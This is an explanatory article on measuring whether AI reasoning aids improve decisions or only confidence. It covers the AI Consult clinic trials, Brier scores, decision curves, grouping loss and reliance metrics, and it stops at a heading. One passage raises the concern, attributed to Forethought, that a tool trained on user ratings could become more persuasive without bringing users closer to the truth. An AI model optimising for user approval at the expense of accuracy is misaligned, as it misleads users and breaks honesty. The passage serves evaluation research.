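# Measuring Whether AI Reasoning Aids Improve Decisions or Only Confidence

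## What AI reasoning aids are and what a study of them can measure

An AI reasoning aid, also called an epistemic tool ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), is an AI tool meant to help a person form a belief or make a decision. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an April 2026 article from Forethought, a research group that wants more such tools, describes them as AI products that help people "figure out what's true". A general chatbot counts as one when somebody asks it whether a news story is right or whether to accept a job, but a program that only writes the acceptance letter does not, because it doesn't help the person decide what to believe or do.

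One example is the forecasting assistant sketched in *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the head of Elicit, a company whose software searches and interprets scientific papers. A user asks what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States. The assistant turns the question into several more precise ones, checks them with the user, and lays out possible scenarios with a probability for each. In the sketch, perhaps 80% of them end with California still in the union.

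The same talk describes a claim checker that labels each account on a social network with a verdict on how truthful that person tends to be and the number of checked claims the verdict is based on. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) extends the idea to the whole internet, where any content that may mislead would come with context that a large share of readers find helpful.

The third example is a diagnostic adviser called AI Consult, already in use at the clinics of Penda Health, a primary-care company in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. During a visit, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) reads the clinician's notes in the background. The tool shows a green mark if the model finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red box for a serious one. The clinician may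 open or ignore the yellow bell but must acknowledge the red box before going on.

AI Consult is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces such software to the 1970s. Traditional systems follow if-then rules, such as showing a warning if a doctor orders a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes. Other systems remind a doctor that a test is due or list possible diagnoses. Many of the rules come directly from clinical guidelines. Sutton and colleagues report that doctors have not read and absorbed each new guideline as guideline writers had assumed they would. Software can show the relevant guidance when the doctor is making a decision.

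The makers of all these tools have roughly the same hope, that better information will lead to better beliefs, then to better decisions, and finally to people being better off. Elicit's talk lists "better-advised decision-making" among its aims. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that most of the risk of human extinction comes from "unforced errors", mistakes that nearly everyone in power would want to avoid if they saw the situation clearly. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care*, a 2011 overview, describes a more modest sequence expected in medicine, where decision support improves clinical decisions, which improves what practitioners do, which brings benefits such as higher immunisation rates. Each step is a separate empirical claim, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

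### Five levels of measurement

A study can therefore judge a tool at five levels, from the user's opinion of it down to what happens in the world.

| Level | Forecasting assistant | Claim checker | Diagnostic adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Users like it | They recommend it to colleagues | They keep it switched on | They rate it highly in a survey |
| 2. Users feel surer | They put a higher probability on their own forecast being right | They have less doubt about whether a post is true | They have less doubt about the diagnosis |
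| 3. Users answer more accurately | Their probabilities lie closer to what happens | They tell true posts from false ones more often | Experts find fewer errors in their diagnoses |
| 4. Users act differently | They drop a plan or buy insurance | They stop passing on false posts | They prescribe a different drug |
| 5. Results improve | They lose less money | Fewer people buy a useless cure | More patients recover |

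Level two needs the most care. Confidence here means the probability a person gives to their own answer being right. Suppose someone is 60% sure of their answers and right 60% of the time. With a tool they become 90% sure but are still right 60% of the time. They feel better off and will probably say so in a survey, but they are now more likely to stake something on a wrong answer. Whether a gain in confidence is good depends on what happens at level three. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. A drop in confidence can also help, as when a tool makes people doubt a wrong answer.

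A tool can fail at one level and still succeed at a later one. An alert that every doctor hates, for example, might still save lives. But success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next, as shown by AI Consult, which researchers have examined at nearly every level.

### AI Consult from level one to level five

Two large studies have examined the tool. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in early 2025 to clinicians with and without it; OpenAI paid for the work and took part in the analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomized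 trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves results for patients.

In the survey by Korom and colleagues, every respondent who had the tool said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with access answered, so clinicians who liked the tool may be over-represented. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers an earlier version, which clinicians had to call up themselves. Users gave feedback on 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of that feedback was positive.

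There is little evidence on whether clinicians also feel surer, because neither of the two large studies reports how sure they were of particular diagnoses. The mixed-methods evaluation found that clinicians' confidence in the tool grew with time, but that is different from confidence in their own answers. The closest to direct evidence is a comment from Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, who tells a reporter in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that it is nice to have a "second thumbs-up or thumbs-down". A clinician who took the tool's green rating to mean "correct" would still be wrong fairly often. When Korom and colleagues had independent physicians grade a sample of visits, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of those where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its final rating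 of the treatment was green. The ratings are still informative, since the error rates under red were far higher (46.2% and 68.1%).

Njeri also describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. Prompted by a yellow box to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. This story cannot show how often the tool makes such a difference, or how often clinicians catch the same defect unaided. Measuring that requires a control group of people who work without the tool over the same period, to show what would have happened anyway. It also requires randomization, which means assigning the tool by chance so that the two groups differ only by luck in everything else. Agweyu and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who deliver much of Kenya's primary care, assigning 52 to the tool and 51 to the control group. All of a clinician's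 patients were in that clinician's group, which is called cluster randomization. Otherwise, clinicians would switch between advice and no advice from one patient to the next, and what they learned from the tool would affect the visits without it.

The tool did well at level three. Experts read the notes of 2,000 visits, and the odds that the notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. This one lies entirely above 1, the value that would mean no difference. The result for treatment plans was almost the same (1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34).

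The results for clinicians' actions were more mixed. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever showed no clear change, though that subgroup was small. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient. The earlier study suggests that management matters as much as software. At its start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, this fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The trial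 added no such incentives.

The trial's main measure of patient outcomes was treatment failure within 14 days, which covers events such as death or symptoms that do not clear up. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw percentages and the adjusted ratio point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. A single clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and under 9% of the controls.

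The interval is compatible with both a large reduction in the odds of failure and a slight increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the absolute effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Failures were too rare for the trial to show whether the tool helps patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

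### Process and outcome

Donabedian (1966), in *Evaluating the quality of medical care*, separated the process of care from its outcome. Process covers whether the doctor took a proper history, ordered the right tests, had grounds for the diagnosis and chose a fitting treatment, while outcome covers whether the patient survived, recovered or regained function. (He also proposed studying structure, such as equipment and staff qualifications.) On the five levels, expert-graded diagnoses and changed prescriptions are process measures, and treatment failure is an outcome measure. Liking and confidence describe the user's state of mind, so they measure neither process nor outcome.

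Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care, and one of his examples shows why. Doctors considered it good medicine to fix a dislocated hip joint in a certain position, but this could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. A study that checked only whether doctors followed the accepted procedure would have given this care the highest rating.

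He also described the problems with judging care by its outcomes. Many things besides care affect them, some take decades to appear, and a bad outcome doesn't show which step went wrong. Korom and colleagues found another problem. Patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had received the medicines they wanted. Treating "did not go to another clinic" as a sign of good care would therefore have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

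Most process measures rely on written records, and Donabedian asked whether a grader who reads a record is judging the care or the record. This matters for AI Consult because the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study by Korom and colleagues, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The better grades may therefore partly reflect fuller notes about much the same care, and nobody can tell from the notes alone how much.

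### What medicine can and cannot teach

Medicine is still the best place to look for evidence about advice from computers, because the decisions affect real patients, clinics and hospitals record deaths and admissions even when no one is running a study, and many randomized trials have tested decision support. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (2018) cites earlier summaries that found modest average gains in adherence to guidelines and modest reductions in illness. Some systems in those summaries changed practice a great deal, others hardly changed it, and a few did unintended harm.

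The main limit of this comparison is the standard of correctness. Medicine often has a guideline, so a study of a doctor's software can count how often the doctor followed it. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, or whether a philosophical argument is sound, there is no guideline to check the answer against. Even in medicine, the standard is less reliable than it looks. When two physicians graded the same visit for Korom and colleagues, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

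In a 2024 essay, Forethought suggests a simple experiment in which people talk with an AI about a topic and researchers then test whether they answer related questions better or worse than before. This works when the correct answers are known. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, though a question about the 2040s will take many years to resolve. Conceptual questions may have no answers to check against, and in a later article Forethought asks what makes a clarification "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". It argues that people are poor judges of this in the moment, so a developer who trains a tool on what users find helpful could end up with one that is more persuasive but brings users no closer to the truth. User ratings would not reveal this problem, because the tool was trained to score well on them.

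## How to score confidence, accuracy and the value of a decision

To tell whether a gain in confidence is deserved, a researcher has to know which answers were right and how likely the person thought each was to be right. Many studies collect only a confidence rating. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), for example, asked people who were trying to spot fake hotel reviews to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. If a group's average rises from four to six with a tool, its members feel surer, but a researcher can't tell whether six is too high because it doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers. If people state probabilities instead, the researcher can check them against the results, since about 80 of every 100 answers given at 80% should be right.

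### The Brier score and its parts

Giving good probabilities takes two skills, calibration and resolution. To check calibration, a researcher groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Resolution is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and it is higher when those shares differ more between groups. Someone who gets 60% of questions right and says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. If they are instead right on 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence and on half of those they give with 50% confidence, they have both skills.

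The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, depends on both skills. Write the confidence as a number from 0 to 1, take its distance from 1 if the answer was right or from 0 if it was wrong, square that distance, and average over all the answers. A right answer at 70% costs 0.09 and a wrong one costs 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. (Brier's original version gives exactly twice these values for yes-or-no questions, so published scores are not always comparable.)

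The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose someone believes that their answer has a 70% chance of being right. If they say so, they can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100% they can expect 0.30, and if they retreat to 50% they get 0.25. In general, a person who believes q and states p can expect

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first part depends on what they say, and it is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if people get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe, and only then. Plain distances would not work. Under that rule the same person could expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a dishonest 100%, so exaggeration would pay. (All this assumes that people care about their score, for instance because their payment depends on it.)

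Now take a person who answers 100 two-option questions without help, gets 60 right, and gives a confidence of 65% each time. With an AI reasoning aid they get 65 right and say 85% each time. The aid has made them more accurate, and their Brier score has got worse. The score splits into three parts, which show why:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence level that were right, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and the overall share right, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong.

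| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 65 |
| Stated confidence | 65% | 85% |
| Calibration error | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2400 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.2675 |

The five extra right answers improved the score by 0.0125, but overconfidence worsened it by 0.0375. The aided person would have scored better by choosing every answer by coin toss and stating 50% confidence. Resolution is zero in both columns because the stated confidence never varied, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

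Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that happens one time in a hundred scores about 0.01, and one who gives 50% to a fair coin scores 0.25, though neither knows anything beyond the base rate. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* therefore recommends comparing scores only within one population, and against a baseline that always predicts the average rate. So a study of an aid should give aided and unaided people the same questions, or questions drawn at random from the same pool.

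### What the probabilities are worth when someone acts on them

Whether the aided person is worse off depends on what they do with their answers. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and doing nothing gains 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting on it gains p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the general rule that the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 4/(4 + 1).

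The unaided person, who is 65% confident, never acts and ends with 0. The aided person, who is 85% confident, acts every time, gains 65, loses 4 × 35 = 140, and ends at −75.

This calculation is already a standard tool in medicine, where researchers use it to judge software that predicts disease. Vickers and Elkin set it out in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because that threshold shows how the patient weighs the two possible mistakes. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The value of a prediction model to people with a given threshold is its net benefit:

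net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × threshold/(1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of patients, a true positive is a sick patient whom the model would send for treatment, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom it would send. The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to compare costs in euros with sales in dollars. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to sending 7 sick patients in every 100 for treatment and no healthy ones.

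The formula fits the worked example if acting on a right answer counts as a true positive. At a threshold of 80%, the factor is 4, so the aided person's net benefit is 0.65 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.75 per question, which matches the example's loss of 75 per hundred questions.

People differ in their thresholds, so the analyst repeats the sum for a range of them and plots the results as a decision curve. Two default strategies, treating everybody and treating nobody, go on the same plot. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues did this with 740 men who had undergone biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. Their model did better than a biopsy for every man once the threshold reached about 10%, and they thought most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. Here are a few points on the curve for the worked example, with the result per 100 questions:

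| Threshold for acting | Loss when wrong, for a gain of 1 when right | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0 | −16.7 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | −75 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

So the same aid, for the same users and answers, helps when mistakes have minor consequences, does harm at thresholds between 65% and 85%, and makes no difference at very high stakes, because nobody acts. A person who has to pick one of two options, with equal stakes on each side, is in the first row and should want the aid despite its effect on their calibration.

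The Brier score does not account for stakes, as Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. One of their test cases compares two models that are miscalibrated in opposite directions. In a simple version, two people each get 70 of 100 questions right, but one always reports 60% confidence and the other always reports 80%. Both have a Brier score of 0.22. If a right action gains one point and a wrong one loses two, acting is worthwhile only above about 67% confidence, so the first person never acts and the second finishes 10 points ahead. If a wrong action loses three points, the threshold rises to 75% and the second person finishes 20 points behind.

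*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for when miscalibration reduces the value of decisions. The formula was written for software that outputs probabilities, but it works equally well for a person. If the stated probability and the true share of right answers fall on the same side of the threshold, miscalibration does no harm. The unaided person, for example, says 65% and is right 60% of the time, and both figures are below the 80% threshold. If the stated probability and the true share fall on opposite sides, the value lost per case is the gain plus the loss, multiplied by the distance between the true share and the threshold. For the aided person, that is 5 × |0.65 − 0.80| = 0.75 per case, or 75 per hundred cases, as before.

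Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that moving the threshold can remove this loss without changing the probabilities, provided that the success rate never falls as the stated probability rises. For example, users who have learned that they are right only 65% of the time when they say "85%" can decline to act on that stated probability.

That repair only brings the aided person back to zero, the same result as without the aid. The five extra right answers don't help with this decision, because 65% is still too low to act on. Better resolution would help. Suppose the aid let them pick out 40 questions on which they said 87.5% and got 35 right, while they said 50% on the other 60 and got 30 right. They would still have 65 right answers, but they would act on the 40, gain 35, lose 20 and finish 15 ahead, with a Brier score of 0.194.

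Net benefit measures the value of the decisions people would make if they acted exactly when their stated probability passed the threshold. Real people may not do this, and some will say 85% and still do nothing. An evaluation of an aid therefore has to record what people chose as well as the probability they stated.

### Good decisions with bad results

Someone who acts on a well-founded 90% confidence, gaining 1 if right and losing 4 if wrong, has made a good decision, because it gains 0.5 on average. One time in ten the person still loses 4, and an observer who saw only that case would call the decision a mistake.

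Judging each person on more cases helps, but slowly. About 7% of people who each make ten such decisions will end up behind, even though every decision was sound. About 9% of people who act ten times on answers that have only a 65% chance of being right will finish ahead. A researcher who judged individuals by their winnings would therefore sometimes rate reckless people above careful ones.

Because luck affects results, researchers have a reason to score the stated probability and the choice as well as the result. If the true chances are known, as in an experiment with constructed gambles, they can remove the effect of luck by valuing each choice by its expected payoff. In a clinic, where nobody knows the true chances, they can design a trial with enough patients for luck to average out, or ask experts whether each choice was reasonable, though expert grading has its own problems.

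### Errors that cancel out

Someone who reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration checks can also miss errors when overconfidence in some answers cancels out underconfidence in others within the same group. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a paper on large language models' confidence, points out that this can happen at every confidence level at once, so that a calibration check detects no problem.

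Suppose an aid reports 85% confidence in each of 200 answers, 100 about health and 100 about law. It is right on 95 of the health questions and 75 of the legal ones, so its overall accuracy is also 85%. If acting on a right answer gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 4, a user who trusts the 85% figure acts on all 200 answers, gains 170 points, loses 120 and ends 50 ahead. A user who knew the accuracy for each subject would act only on the health answers and end 75 ahead. Recalibration cannot recover the 25-point difference, because the average confidence is already correct and the loss comes from treating the two subjects alike.

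Statisticians call this kind of error grouping loss, the variation in true probabilities among cases that received the same stated probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure how much worse decisions are when based on imperfect probabilities instead of the true ones, and split that loss into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping. They can calculate the miscalibration part exactly from a calibration curve. For grouping they give only an upper and a lower bound, because the same amount of variation can do a lot of harm or none. If every true probability within a group is above the threshold for acting, then acting is the right decision in every case and the variation does no harm.

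In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) built estimators for grouping loss and for excess decision risk, which is how much worse decisions turn out on average than they would if the decision-maker knew the true probabilities. They found substantial grouping loss in language models answering questions, with less in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The method can also identify subgroups of questions on which a model is systematically overconfident or underconfident. In one application, a system passed answers with high excess risk to a stronger model and achieved higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

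The work is about machines, but the method also applies to people who use them. A study could report calibration separately for easy and hard questions, or for topics where the aid is strong and where it is weak. If users are overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, the errors may cancel and make overall calibration look excellent.

### Knowing when one is right

Psychologists call resolution "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning how well a person's confidence separates their correct responses from their incorrect ones. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) use an extreme case to show how much it can differ from calibration. Someone gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Their sensitivity is perfect because the two ratings fully separate right answers from wrong ones, but their calibration is terrible because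 the answers they rate at 99% are never right.

A common measure of this ability to separate cases is the area under the curve, or AUC. Applied to confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the figures. In an example from the 2019 guide to decision curves, dividing every risk estimate from a cancer model by ten leaves its AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would probably skip the biopsy. A 2023 paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describes a similar conflict between two real models for predicting prostate cancer. One had the better AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, and neither fact is enough to decide which model a doctor should use.

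When a task becomes easier, people also find it easier to see which of their answers are wrong. If people with an aid show higher sensitivity than people without one, the difference may therefore be only a by-product of their higher accuracy. Servajean and Servajean recommend a three-step correction that psychologists already use.

1. Measure how well the person tells the two kinds of case apart, such as fake and genuine reviews. The measure is called d′ ("d prime"). It treats each case as leaving a noisy impression on the person, and gives the distance between the average impressions left by the two kinds, in standard deviations of the noise.
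2. Work out what d′ an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the person actually gave. This is called meta-d′.
3. Divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the person used all the information behind their answers when they rated their confidence, and a lower ratio means that they used only part of it.

They tested this on three language models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508), which had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". All the ratios were clearly below 1. GPT-5 was much better at the missing-word task, with a d′ more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in the ratio were inconclusive, so there was no firm evidence that its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Mistral's model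 the ratio also varied between tasks, so a good result on one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

The method relies on the noisy-impression model being roughly right, and Servajean and Servajean cite recent work that casts doubt on whether the ratio is independent of accuracy and of general overconfidence. The ratio can also rise above 1 if new information, such as advice from an AI, arrives between the answer and the confidence rating. A study that records the answer before the advice and the confidence after it would overstate people's self-knowledge by including what they learned from the tool, so it needs separate confidence ratings for the first and final answers.

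### Reliance on advice

None of these scores shows how a person used the advice. To measure that, Schemmer and colleagues record whether the person's first answer, the advice, and the person's final answer are each right or wrong in every case. Here is an example with 100 cases, simplified by assuming that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right at the end |
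|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 73 |

The person alone would have got 60 right and the AI alone 80. An ideal user, who always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it, would have got 90. The actual user accepted 18 of the 30 good corrections and abandoned 5 of the 10 right answers that differed from the AI's.

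Schemmer and colleagues sum this up in two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, here 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, here 5 of 10 cases, or 50%. The 12 cases in which the person rejected right advice are underreliance, and the 5 in which they gave up a right answer are overreliance.

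Some researchers don't use the first answer and count every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance. In the example, that would be 15 cases out of 20, although in 10 of them the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this count combines people the AI misled with people who would have made the same mistake anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler count, ten used the two ratios, and two used a third scheme. They also conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on advice appropriately.

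Counting how often people change their minds is no substitute either, though Raees and Papangelis found eight studies that report it. The person in the example switched 23 times. If every switch had corrected a wrong answer, they would have finished with 83 right. If 10 of the switches had instead given up all 10 of their disputed right answers, and the other 13 had corrected wrong ones, they would have finished with 63.

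The figure of 83 also helps to explain the user's loss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that studies should separate two losses: the loss from following advice too often or too rarely, and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The user fell 17 short of the ideal 90. In a rough version of that split, seven of those are due to switching too rarely, because even 23 perfectly placed switches would have given only 83. The other ten are due to switching in the wrong cases. This version is harsh on the user because it compares them with someone who has perfect hindsight, but it suggests a different remedy for each loss. Encouraging the user to trust the AI more could recover the seven, while only better information about when the AI is wrong could recover the ten.

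Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The user in the example doesn't meet this standard, because they scored 73 with advice, 13 more than they scored alone, but would have scored 80 by accepting everything the AI said. Schemmer and colleagues accept that always following the AI is the right policy when it is better on average and its errors are random, so that nobody could spot them. But a user who did this would have a relative self-reliance of zero, which on its own looks like blind trust. A low ratio is therefore evidence of a fault in the user only if they could have recognised the bad advice.

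A reliance score can also improve without any gain in judgement. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases with appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points but showed no sign of helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. Reporting the ratios for AI reliance and self-reliance separately guards against mistaking this for better judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher AI reliance and lower self-reliance, which a single combined score could easily have hidden.

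Both ratios leave out the cases in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, 60 of the 100 here. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them on purpose, because if all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whom the person relied on. For a study of confidence, though, the ten cases in which both were wrong may be the most dangerous. Suppose the AI's agreement raises the person's confidence in those ten answers from 65% to 95%. The person still gets 73 answers right, and the reliance ratios remain 18/30 and 5/10. But the Brier score worsens by 0.048, nearly twice as much as in the first example, and with any threshold for acting between 65% and 95%, the person will now act on ten wrong answers they would otherwise have left alone.

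## Trials that followed patients to their outcomes

Hospitals can test a computer alert fairly cheaply because the software that shows it can also choose at random which patients' doctors will see it, and the patients' records already contain the results. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert this way with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The patients had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and it is associated with a nearly tenfold increase in deaths in hospital. It causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases even though a common blood test reveals it, so an alert seemed likely to help.

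### Kidney injury alerts

When someone authorized to order treatment opened the chart of a patient in the alert group, a window popped up. It showed a notice of the kidney injury, an option to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list, and a link to a menu of tests. Clinicians who clicked to agree or disagree did not see the window again for 48 hours.

For the control group, the software computed and recorded alerts but did not show them. All patients in both groups had therefore met the same criteria, and follow-up began when the alert first appeared or would have appeared. These silent alerts also let the researchers count how many clinicians opened each chart, typically seven in both groups.

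Each patient was cared for by many clinicians, so Wilson and colleagues had to randomize patients instead of clinicians. Doctors could therefore apply what they learned from the alert to control patients, which could shrink the difference between the groups. The researchers enlarged the trial by 20% to allow for this, and found no sign that the effect changed as the trial went on.

| | Alert | Usual care |
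|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine tested | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney injury recorded as a diagnosis | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Kidney specialist consulted | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Injury worsened, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Clinicians evidently noticed the alert, since they ordered somewhat more fluids and tests and recorded the diagnosis more often. But the primary outcome, the main measure chosen in advance, hardly differed between the groups. It was whether the injury got worse or the patient needed dialysis or died within 14 days. The relative risk (the risk in the alert group divided by the risk in the control group) was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. Wilson and colleagues had decided beforehand that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians. The interval includes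 a reduction of 7% at most, so this is a firm negative result.

One likely reason is that there is no proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general. Recording the diagnosis helps only if it leads to useful care, and it isn't clear that the extra fluids were useful. Specialist advice might have helped, but the alert did not lead to more of it. That may be unusual. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which pools studies of such alerts, found an average increase of 45% in specialist consultations, though results differed greatly between studies.

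### Deaths at two hospitals

The alert's effect seemed to differ between hospitals. Wilson and colleagues had planned from the start to report each hospital separately. Early in the trial, before the alerts began at the hospitals where problems later appeared, they added a formal test for such differences. The result was borderline (p = 0.05). If the alert worked the same way everywhere, differences at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty.

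The researchers divided the hospitals into four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals only afterwards, when they were looking for an explanation. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group (59 people) died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the control group (33 people). At the teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but the difference could be due to chance.

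A post hoc analysis is one that researchers choose after seeing the data. Statisticians trust these analyses less because someone who tries enough ways of dividing the patients will find a striking difference by chance. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, and the p-value of 0.003 for the deaths is not adjusted for that. The hospitals also differed in many ways besides teaching status.

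Still, the finding is hard to dismiss. Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, which is still above 1 (interval 1.08 to 2.31). The control group's death rate also matched the rate at the same hospitals before the trial, so the difference was not due to unusually few deaths in that group.

Wilson and colleagues found no mechanism for the deaths after checking fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, which staff saw the alerts, and how many other alerts staff had to deal with. They suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from something more important, or pushed them to act when it was better to wait. Larger hospitals may have had safeguards against the resulting mistakes. They describe these results as "hypothesis generating" and think it premature to blame the lack of teaching. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that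 the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to run the trial without patients' consent, "proved incorrect". That claim is too strong given how cautiously they interpret the results.

A study limited to process measures would have reported more tests and fuller records but missed the deaths, whether or not they reflected a real effect.

### Alerts about particular drugs

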